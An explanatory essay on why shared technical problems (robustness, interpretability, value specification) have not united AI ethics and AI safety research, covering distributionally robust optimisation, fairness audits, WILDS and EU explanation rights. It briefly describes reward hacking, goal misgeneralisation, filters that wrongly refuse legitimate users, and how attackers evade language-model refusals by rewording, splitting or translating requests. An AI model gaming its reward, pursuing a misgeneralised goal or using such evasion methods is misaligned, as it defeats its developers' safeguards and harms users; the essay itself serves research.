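# Why robustness, interpretability and value specification did not produce a joint research agenda for AI ethics and AI safety

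## The two research communities and the problems proposed as common ground

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI, and many of its members publish at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The AI safety community studies how to prevent accidents, loss of human control and catastrophe as AI systems become more capable. Both communities work on making models robust, making them interpretable and getting human values into them. Since 2016 several authors have proposed such technical problems as common ground, but the two communities still work mostly apart. Whether that is a failure depends on what a joint agenda would have to contain.

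### Origins, venues and concerns

The ethics community grew out of worry about discrimination by software already in use. According to Dean, Gilbert and colleagues' *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), awareness of bias in data-driven systems began to spread among data-mining researchers in the mid-2000s. Interest grew after the American news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in the use of machine learning to inform pretrial detention decisions, and after legal writers argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. In 2018 a series of workshops became a conference, which has been called ACM FAccT since 2020. The conference announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees for its first meeting, at New York University's law school. One of the two best-paper awards went to a study of risk prediction in screening calls to a child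 maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2026 the conference accepted 325 of 985 submissions, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Of those papers, 115 focused mainly on evaluation and only 32 on the development and deployment of systems.

AI safety has more philosophical origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that the outcomes of superhuman AI are so extreme, good or bad, that research on controlling it has to come first. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built by current methods to escape control and kill everyone. Effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing extinction risk as a moral priority, has heavily influenced the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*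 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. Safety researchers meet at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences, and much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that the split, often described as near-term versus long-term, involves four separate choices: whether to study present or much more advanced systems, immediate or distant impacts, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest. A researcher can take the near-term side on some and the long-term side on others. For example, someone who asks whether unjust decisions by today's algorithms will produce irreversible inequality is studying present capabilities and distant impacts, and fits neither camp.

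The venues do not keep the subjects strictly apart either. The call for papers for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026) lists fairness, interpretability, value alignment and the scalable oversight of AI systems under a single heading, and ACM FAccT invites evaluations of safety, fairness and explainability. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with the foundation ICT4Peace among the participants. At the second, held in Paris a year later, the German research centre DFKI helped to organise a workshop on interdisciplinary collaboration. Researchers who want to meet the other community can therefore do so, but it is harder to say what the two would work on together.

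### Three problems in plain words

A model is robust if it keeps working when its inputs change. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes robustness as how well a model handles different distributions of data, including data unlike anything in its training set. The difference between training data and the data a model receives in use is usually called distribution shift. A model that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's machines may do badly on X-rays from another's, and its output may show no sign of uncertainty.

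Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. Neural networks are hard to interpret because their behavior comes from training rather than from handwritten rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs score well, and people cannot read those settings as reasons for an output.

Value specification means stating or learning what an AI system should aim for or respect. Developers can rarely write down what they really want, so they choose a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for it. A blog post in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) gives the example of social media feeds. Platforms build them to maximise clicks, as a proxy for showing people what they like, and some critics argue that the feeds then shift people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to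 predict.

Robustness, interpretability and value specification recur, under slightly different names, whenever safety researchers map their field. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation). *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey, ranked interpretability and explainability as the strongest research topic for the near term and value alignment as the most important for the long term. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a later research agenda, divides the work of building trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification. Ethics researchers more often write about transparency than interpretability, and they tend to ask whose values a system serves before asking how to encode them. But the two communities' subjects overlap, and the proposals for common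 ground start from that overlap.

### The proposals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, was the most influential safety agenda of the deep-learning period. It was meant to move the subject away from speculation about superintelligence and towards experiments that machine-learning researchers could run immediately. The paper described an accident as a case where a human designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

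The designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside mobile phones, but it cannot keep asking the staff whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). Learning may also go wrong when the objective is sound. The robot may try using a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or clean an office with the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift).

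Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues list neighbouring topics, including fairness and transparency, and predict "fruitful intersection" with their own five problems. They also expect practical work on present systems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. This basic case for common ground is reasonable, but two details of the agenda make it less complete than it looks. Interpretability is not one of the five problems and appears, as transparency, among the neighbouring topics. The definition of an accident also depends on what the designer intended, so it is hard to apply to a system that does what its designer wanted but harms people whom the designer did not consider or did not mind harming. Amodei and colleagues come close to this issue once, when they write that avoiding side effects is really a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, but they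 develop the thought as a problem about how an agent models the people around it and leave to others the question of whether the designer had the right aim.

Other authors started from the quarrel between the communities. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their mutual interest in AI. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, of which Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director, summarises the paper as arguing that debate about AI's impacts often splits into two camps, that this split is a mistake, and that the connections between the two perspectives deserve more attention. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's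 phrase "two seemingly separate communities", which Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, suggests that the research was already connected and the researchers had failed to notice.

The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had been similarly unworried, for different reasons. It argued that immediate and longer-term safety work hardly compete, because they draw on two growing pools of funding with little overlap and attract different people. Someone who cares most about social justice will probably work on algorithmic bias, and someone who cares most about the distant future will probably work on superintelligence. This is a fair answer to the fear of competition, but groups with separate funding and motives do not usually start joint projects.

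*Bridging the gap* proposed collaboration on policy through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people back the same measure for different reasons. Such an agreement can support a statute, but it is harder to sustain in a research programme, whose members must at some point agree on whether an experiment succeeded. More recent proposals have returned to technical matters. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, because both deal with opaque models, and accountability with scalable oversight, because both concern reliable human supervision. Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi have linked fairer algorithms to AI safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend using shared research problems to connect the two communities.

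### Why a technique is not a problem statement

These pairings show that the two communities share obstacles, such as opacity, and could often use the same techniques against them. One such technique is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information the network holds. A problem statement is more demanding than a technique because it must specify which failure to prevent, for whom, under what conditions, and what would show success.

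*Concrete Problems*, for example, suggests training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then asking it to give well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. The results need not be good, because the paper's concern here is a system that fails silently. A fairness researcher could take the same recogniser and recordings and ask whether people with certain accents get worse transcripts than others. If they do, the researcher can use accurate confidence scores to estimate how badly the system serves those speakers, but the scores don't improve the transcripts.

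Suppose a bank trains a neural network on ten years of repayment records and uses it to approve or refuse loans. An ethics researcher studies it because applicants from one district complain of unexplained refusals. She wants to know whether the model wrongly refuses creditworthy people there more often than elsewhere, and whether refused applicants can get a reason they could contest. A safety researcher studies it because the bank plans to let a successor model set its own lending terms. He wants to know whether training for on-time repayment has taught the model something else, such as favouring borrowers who pay one loan with another, and whether anyone would notice before a recession exposed it. Both researchers probe the network, perhaps with the same code, and find that it has reconstructed applicants' ethnicity from their addresses. She reports this to the regulator, while he takes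 it as proof that the probe works and keeps looking for unintended lessons from the repayment training.

Dean and colleagues offer four axes for describing such differences. They used them to compare AI safety with fair machine learning, the more technical part of the ethics community, and with research on robots and other machines that operate around people. The table lists their terms for the two communities and explains each one.

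| Axis | AI safety | Fair machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value: what makes a system good | Epistemic alignment: the system learns human preferences and allows for uncertainty about them | Distributive guarantees: decisions meet a stated norm for how benefits and errors fall on people |
| Optimization: how the model relates to the world | Mechanism design: fix the desired end and the incentives, and let behaviour follow | Classification: correct the decisions an existing institution already makes |
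| Consensus: how researchers agree on risks | Forecasting, largely by technical experts | Debate among several disciplines and, ideally, the people affected |
| Failure: what to do about a system that falls short | Provable benefit: design the failure out beforehand | Contestability: let people challenge the system, and sometimes refuse it |

These habits can lead to very different work on self-driving cars. According to Dean and colleagues, a safety researcher might model the whole roadway and design incentives that make every road user behave as the model assumes. Fair-machine-learning researchers may care more about collecting data on crashes and assigning responsibility for them than about making crashes rarer. The failure axis probably matters most for a joint agenda. Ethics researchers expect some failure, so they ask what the injured person can do next. They also accept that it may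 be right not to build some technologies, and Dean and colleagues give facial recognition as an example. Safety researchers of the kind in the table hope to prevent failure through design.

This description of AI safety is dated. It relies on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's programme, in which machines learn human preferences under uncertainty, and it fits poorly with later safety work in which researchers attack finished language models to find their weak points or build constraints around models that nobody trusts. Dean and colleagues say that the tastes they describe are not fixed. The axes remain useful as questions to ask about any project presented as serving both communities.

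### Four tests of a joint agenda

A joint agenda is a research programme with a shared problem statement, a shared measure of progress, leaders from both communities, and lasting support from both. These are the four tests of a joint agenda, and having techniques in common is not enough to meet them.

1. A shared problem statement. Researchers from both communities would sign the same account of the failure, the people at risk, the conditions and the evidence of success. The bank's model could pass. "When unemployment rises sharply, wrongful refusals in the worst-affected group of applicants stay below one in twenty, or the model hands the file to a loan officer" is a sentence that the ethics researcher and the safety researcher could both work from.
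2. A shared benchmark. Both communities measure themselves on the same task and score, and each regards a better score as progress on its own problem. If one side borrows the other's dataset to measure something else, that does not count.
3. Projects led by both sides. People with a record in each community choose the questions. A safety team that hires a fairness consultant, or the reverse, has not met this test, however many names are on the paper.
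4. Support that outlasts one project. Funding, posts or a regular venue continue after the first grant or workshop ends.

A project can pass some of these tests and fail others, and partial passes are worth recording. Failing all four is not necessarily a fault, since neighbouring fields often borrow each other's tools and do well without a common programme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, concede that separate lines of inquiry may be worth preserving for their diversity. They also warn that problems that fall between the two communities can be neglected when each keeps to its own agenda. A loan model that treats every group acceptably in good years but disadvantages one of them in a recession would be such a problem.

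## Robustness: errors on disadvantaged groups and failures in unfamiliar conditions

Developers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. Ethics researchers worry that a low average can hide a high error rate in a small group of people, while safety researchers worry that it holds only in conditions like those in the training data. These concerns have the same mathematical form, which makes robustness a promising topic for a joint agenda.

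### A formula both communities can use

The usual alternative to minimising the average is distributionally robust optimisation, which picks the model that does best in the worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, x for an input, y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. P is one distribution of cases the model might be given, and 𝔼 averages the loss over it. Q is the set of distributions researchers want the model to work well on. The inner part of the formula finds the distribution in Q with the highest average loss, and the outer part finds the settings that make this highest loss as small as possible.

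The mathematics works for any Q, so researchers have to choose one. A fairness researcher may include one distribution for each demographic group, while a safety researcher may include environments missing from the training data or inputs that an attacker could construct. Including everything works poorly because a very broad Q produces overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible cases, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

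Suppose a bank has two models for deciding on loans. Group A makes up 90% of the bank's applicants and group B 10%. The last column gives each model's error rate in an unfamiliar environment, such as a recession.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Unfamiliar environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 12% | 9.3% | 40% |

A bank that minimises average error picks model 1. If it minimises worst-case error instead, its choice depends on what Q contains. If Q contains groups A and B, the worst-case errors are 35% for model 1 and 12% for model 2, so the bank picks model 2. If Q contains only the unfamiliar environment, the errors are 20% and 40%, so it picks model 1. If Q contains both groups and the unfamiliar environment, the worst-case errors are 35% and 40%, so it picks model 1 again. The bank could truthfully call that last choice robust, even though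 group B is no better off than under ordinary training.

Each model's average error also depends on who applies. Once group B makes up more than about 15% of applicants, model 2, the fairness researcher's choice, also has the lower average error, which makes it the better model for the bank as a whole. A safety researcher would call this change in the mix of applicants a distribution shift.

### Errors on disadvantaged groups

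The best-known evidence of errors on disadvantaged groups comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

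| System | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the gap arose because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people of many skin types. The gap remained, and the only people Microsoft's system misclassified in these portraits were darker-skinned women.

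This design keeps conditions as steady as possible to isolate the effect of who is in the picture. A test of robustness to unfamiliar conditions would generally vary the conditions instead. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs but left testing this to later work. They also found that IBM's system, the only one to report confidence scores, gave its lowest scores for darker-skinned women. Low confidence can serve as a warning, but, as with the speech recogniser in *Concrete Problems*, it does not correct the errors.

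An audit of this kind requires group labels, which many online services do not have. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need for them by defining Q as a ball, meaning every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as two distributions weight the same cases more differently. If the smallest group worth protecting makes up a share α of users, a ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is large enough to contain that group's distribution, whoever its members are. The radius is 16 for a group of 20% and 81 for a group of 10%. Minimising the worst loss in the ball therefore limits the loss of every group of at least that size. In practice, training ignores cases whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the rest.

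Hashimoto and colleagues worried about a feedback loop. People whom a speech recogniser serves badly stop using it, so the next version has less data on them and serves them worse. In a simulation that began with two groups of equal size, ordinary training usually failed one group after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy near 80%. They then trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 crowd workers to type tweets with them. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85, but results for the majority dialect were slightly worse. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the experiment measured how well the systems served a dialect, not how its speakers would react. They used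 the workers' answers to simulate effects over time.

The paper presents its method as an application of John Rawls's difference principle, under which a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. But it warns against using the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the cases with the highest loss may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Many researchers took up algorithmic fairness because of those decisions.

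Sagawa and colleagues returned to known groups. In their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), Q contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the formula reduces to minimising that loss. They tested the method on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. Each dataset had a misleading pattern. For example, most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

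At first the method barely helped on two of the three datasets. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so the training loss of every group is already close to zero and the method has little left to minimise. The errors appear only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results when they stopped training early or penalised large weights. Both changes prevented a perfect fit, so training had to trade off performance between groups. Accuracy on the worst group then rose from 63.7% to 91.4% for birds, from 47.8% to 88.9% for celebrities and from 66.4% to 77.7% for sentences. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

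These are large gains for a small loss, and a fairness researcher could use the method without changes. But only one of the three datasets has groups of people, and its smallest group is blond men. Group DRO is a technique in the sense used earlier, because it protects whichever groups its user names and leaves someone else to decide which groups matter and why.

### Attacks, unfamiliar conditions and wrong goals

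Safety researchers give more attention to conditions that a developer did not foresee or that somebody arranged on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, write its aim as

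$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

where f is the model, 𝓛 the loss, δ the attacker's change to the input and ε the largest change allowed. This is the worst-case formula again. Q now contains every distribution that an attacker could produce by altering each training input by up to ε. It says nothing about the people in the data, and the attacker may be interested in any of them.

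Unfamiliar conditions can also arise without an attacker. A model may then simply become less accurate, but some systems stay competent and do the wrong thing, which safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In a new environment, it kept collecting keys skilfully, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

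*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation precisely. Let R be the reward that the developers intend and R′ some other reward. The agent behaves as if it were maximising R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, but doing so also maximises R only in the training environments. Developers who watch the agent only in training therefore cannot tell which reward it has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to systems trained by methods other than reinforcement learning. It also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, because otherwise the failure might be incompetence.

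According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this can happen only if the training environments are too similar or if some proxy is correlated with the intended goal during training but not later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the result may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Ordinary improvements can make matters worse. If an agent plans with a biased picture of what its developers want, a more accurate model of the world helps it reach the wrong goal.

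*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the problem to that of classifiers that rely on unreliable features. The work on groups studies such a classifier, a network that looks at the water instead of the bird. In both cases, it should help to train on examples where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer. But Sagawa and colleagues knew beforehand which feature would mislead, whereas safety researchers mostly fear proxies that nobody has thought of, and a Q made of known groups does not include those.

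An error rate is also a poor measure of this danger. Model 2's 40% error rate in the recession could come from scattered mistakes or from consistently approving people who repay one loan with another. The worst-case formula scores both cases the same unless the loss penalizes them differently. Safety researchers disagree about how much ordinary robustness work helps, and Andrew Critch, for example, has rated its value low.

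### When defence against attack widens the gaps

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attack, can widen the gaps in error rate between classes of input. Xu and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten equally large classes. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures of cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, and on cars from 1.8% to 6.1%. It also protected cats less than cars. Under attack, the ordinary model misclassified every image, whereas the adversarially trained model misclassified 82.7% of the cats and 34.3% of the cars.

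They explain the effect with a simplified case in which a straight boundary has to separate two classes of points, one more spread out than the other. The spread-out class is harder to classify because more of its points lie near the boundary or beyond it. An attacker who can move every point by up to ε in effect brings the centres of the two classes closer together, and the best boundary then lies nearer to the harder class. Adversarial training therefore lowers the error of the easier class and raises that of the harder one, so the gap is not just a by-product of lower overall accuracy.

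Whether this is a conflict between robustness and fairness depends partly on the measure. Adversarial training tripled the gap in error rates between cats and cars, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the error rate for cats was about six times that for cars both before and after. Xu and colleagues described the original differences between classes as negligible. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found differences in normally trained models, and concluded that adversarial training tends to increase them.

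More importantly, the classes in these experiments are image categories such as cats, not disadvantaged groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-identification system trained in this way might protect some ethnic communities less than others. That is plausible if the model finds the faces of one community harder to classify, as *Gender Shades* gives reason to suspect, but an experiment on image classes does not establish it. In these papers, "fairness" means equal performance across classes, with no account of who is harmed.

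The technical replies have been fairly successful by their own measures. Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning, which limits how far the error of any class may exceed the average. It separates mistakes on unaltered images from correct answers that a small change could overturn, so developers can correct each kind separately. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) objected that this method made the stronger classes worse. Its own method adjusts the strength of the simulated attack for each class and evens out which wrong classes the attacks aim at. On three image datasets, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 10% over other methods. The conflict between robustness and fairness therefore comes at least partly from how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

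The conflict between protecting unknown minorities and resisting attackers may be harder to remove. Hashimoto and colleagues' method gives extra weight to cases with high loss, because these may come from a neglected minority. An attacker who can add data to the training set can create such cases. Older methods of robust statistics instead discard outliers, which removes the attacker's cases but may also remove the minority's. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust against such an attacker. Group labels would help to distinguish minority cases from the attacker's, but they would require collecting the sensitive information that the method was meant to do without.

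### WILDS: a benchmark with both kinds of shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, is the closest thing to a common test. Some of the datasets test a model on places or sources missing from its training data, such as a new hospital. CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments, tests a toxicity filter on comments that mention particular identities, such as Black, Muslim or female, and scores it by the group for which it does worst. Four datasets combine both kinds of test. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the ten. For comments and product reviews, the "ordinary score" is the average over all cases.

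| Dataset | Hard case | Ordinary score | Hard case, standard training | Hard case, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst identity group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Later years, worst world region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon (star ratings of reviews) | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |

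Group DRO helped on the comments dataset but on none of the others. A method that raises a model's accuracy for a known minority does not seem to prepare the model for a hospital that was not in its training data. The shared formula did not lead to a common solution because the two versions of Q require different remedies.

The satellite images are nevertheless the best evidence for working on both problems together. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. In one test, a model reached 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The gap between regions appeared only when the researchers tested on the later years. An audit by region on images from before 2013 would have missed it, and so would a test on later images that reported only average accuracy. A loan model that treats everyone acceptably until a recession fails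 in the same way.

WILDS was less suited to other fairness problems. Koh and colleagues wanted datasets in which a shift in distribution caused the drop in performance. They tried records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one, and found large differences in performance between racial groups. But training separate models for the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians already accounted for more than 90% of the stops. A more likely cause than distribution shift was noisier data for some groups, possibly as a result of biased policing. Koh and colleagues, who say they oppose stop-and-frisk, left the dataset out. Requiring a shift to cause the drop makes sense for a benchmark of distribution shift, but it excludes cases where the injustice lies in how an institution produced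 the data, which many ethics researchers consider the main problem.

It is hard to establish who adopted WILDS. The project offered free code and a public leaderboard, and later added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 564 stars and 129 forks (bookmarks and copies by other programmers) for the code, which had not changed since January 2024. Those figures indicate a respectable audience among machine-learning researchers. They cannot show that both the fairness and safety communities adopted the benchmark as a measure of their own progress, because they do not identify which field people worked in or whether they wanted the data for another purpose, such as its tumour images.

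AI safety funding probably paid for some of the period's most useful technical work on fairness, without any agreement on a joint programme. The papers by Hashimoto, Sagawa and Koh with their colleagues all acknowledge an award from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophic risks, and all have the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang as a co-author. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 in 2017 for work on AI safety and alignment. The grant's likely topics included resistance to adversarial attacks and models that know what they do not know, but not fairness. Open Philanthropy later gave Liang's group another $1.5 million.

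### Language models and misuse

By 2025 and 2026 much of the work in both communities concerned language models, for which Q is harder to specify. An attacker's change to an image has a maximum size ε, but there is no comparable limit on what a person can type. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and often add a second model as a filter. Attackers try to get around these defences by rewording a request, disguising its purpose or dividing it into parts that look harmless. Safety teams therefore rely heavily on people and programs that try to break the defences, but a low success rate for one set of attacks is weak evidence that the next set will fail. Goal misgeneralisation has also become a more practical concern now that language models carry out long tasks as agents, often in settings unlike those of their training.

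The many evaluation papers at FAccT in 2026 suggest that the auditing tradition *Gender Shades* helped establish remains strong in AI ethics. An auditor of a misuse filter would want to know whose legitimate requests it refuses. CivilComments is a useful precedent, because toxicity filters can learn to treat any mention of an identity as a sign of abuse. A filter against drug misuse could learn a similar shortcut and turn away nurses who ask about overdoses. Developers who tighten the filter after each successful attack may never notice these refusals if they count only the attacks that get through.

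Languages with little training data may offer the clearest shared problem. Koh and colleagues mention them as a source of unequal performance. If a filter works badly in one of these languages, people who speak it may get more wrongful refusals and less protection from harmful answers, while an attacker anywhere can translate a request into that language to get past the filter. The ethics researcher and the safety researcher could then include the same languages in Q, provided they counted both wrongful refusals and successful attacks.

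## Interpretability: explaining a decision to a person and detecting misalignment in a model

Many ethics researchers study interpretability because they think a bank or welfare office that uses a model to turn someone down owes that person a reason they can contest or act on. Without one, a person who was wrongly refused can do little about it. Safety researchers mainly want to know whether a model has aims that its behaviour does not reveal. The two communities therefore need different facts about a model and have developed different methods for finding them.

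### The right to an explanation

In Europe, the applicant's claim to a reason has a legal basis, although lawyers have disagreed about how far it goes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. That person may contest the decision, ask for a human to intervene, and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in the recitals, introductory text that guides how the law is interpreted but is not binding.

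In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before it decides anything, from explaining why the system refused a particular applicant. They read the GDPR as requiring only the general explanation, in part because the right to the specific one appeared only in the non-binding recitals. The European Parliament had proposed putting that right in the binding text, but the final version did not.

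Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a model can be separated from explaining its individual decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who understands the model can work out why it refused a particular person. That argument is sound for a short formula but less useful for a neural network, which nobody fully understands.

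In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, came close to Selbst and Powles's position. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

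The EU's AI Act added a second right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of the decision and the role that a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk uses include credit scoring. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human official makes based on a system's output, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its effect.

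Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, though perhaps to very few systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter and keeps its original date. But the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

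On a literal reading, a bank could keep using today's scoring model without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, giving a similar warning about hiring software. For now, a refused applicant has a more dependable claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

Campaigners for rights to explanation judge an explanation by what a person can do with it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) tells companies that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

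### How to explain a refusal

None of these laws prescribes a technique. The best-known techniques are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a decision after it is made, without full knowledge of the model's internal workings. One example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an applicant's file, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which details most affect the model's score for similar applicants.

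SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. The payout is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and the players are the details in the file. The share of detail *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n details, S is any subset that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the score one would expect knowing only the details in S. The formula averages how much the expected score changes when detail *i* is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the applicant's details.

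A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that changes the decision:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=\text{approve}$$

In this formula, x is the applicant's file, x′ is an altered file, f is the model, and d measures how different the two files are. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR contained no right to such an account. In 2017, they and Chris Russell proposed this method as a way for companies to give people one without disclosing the model's inner workings.

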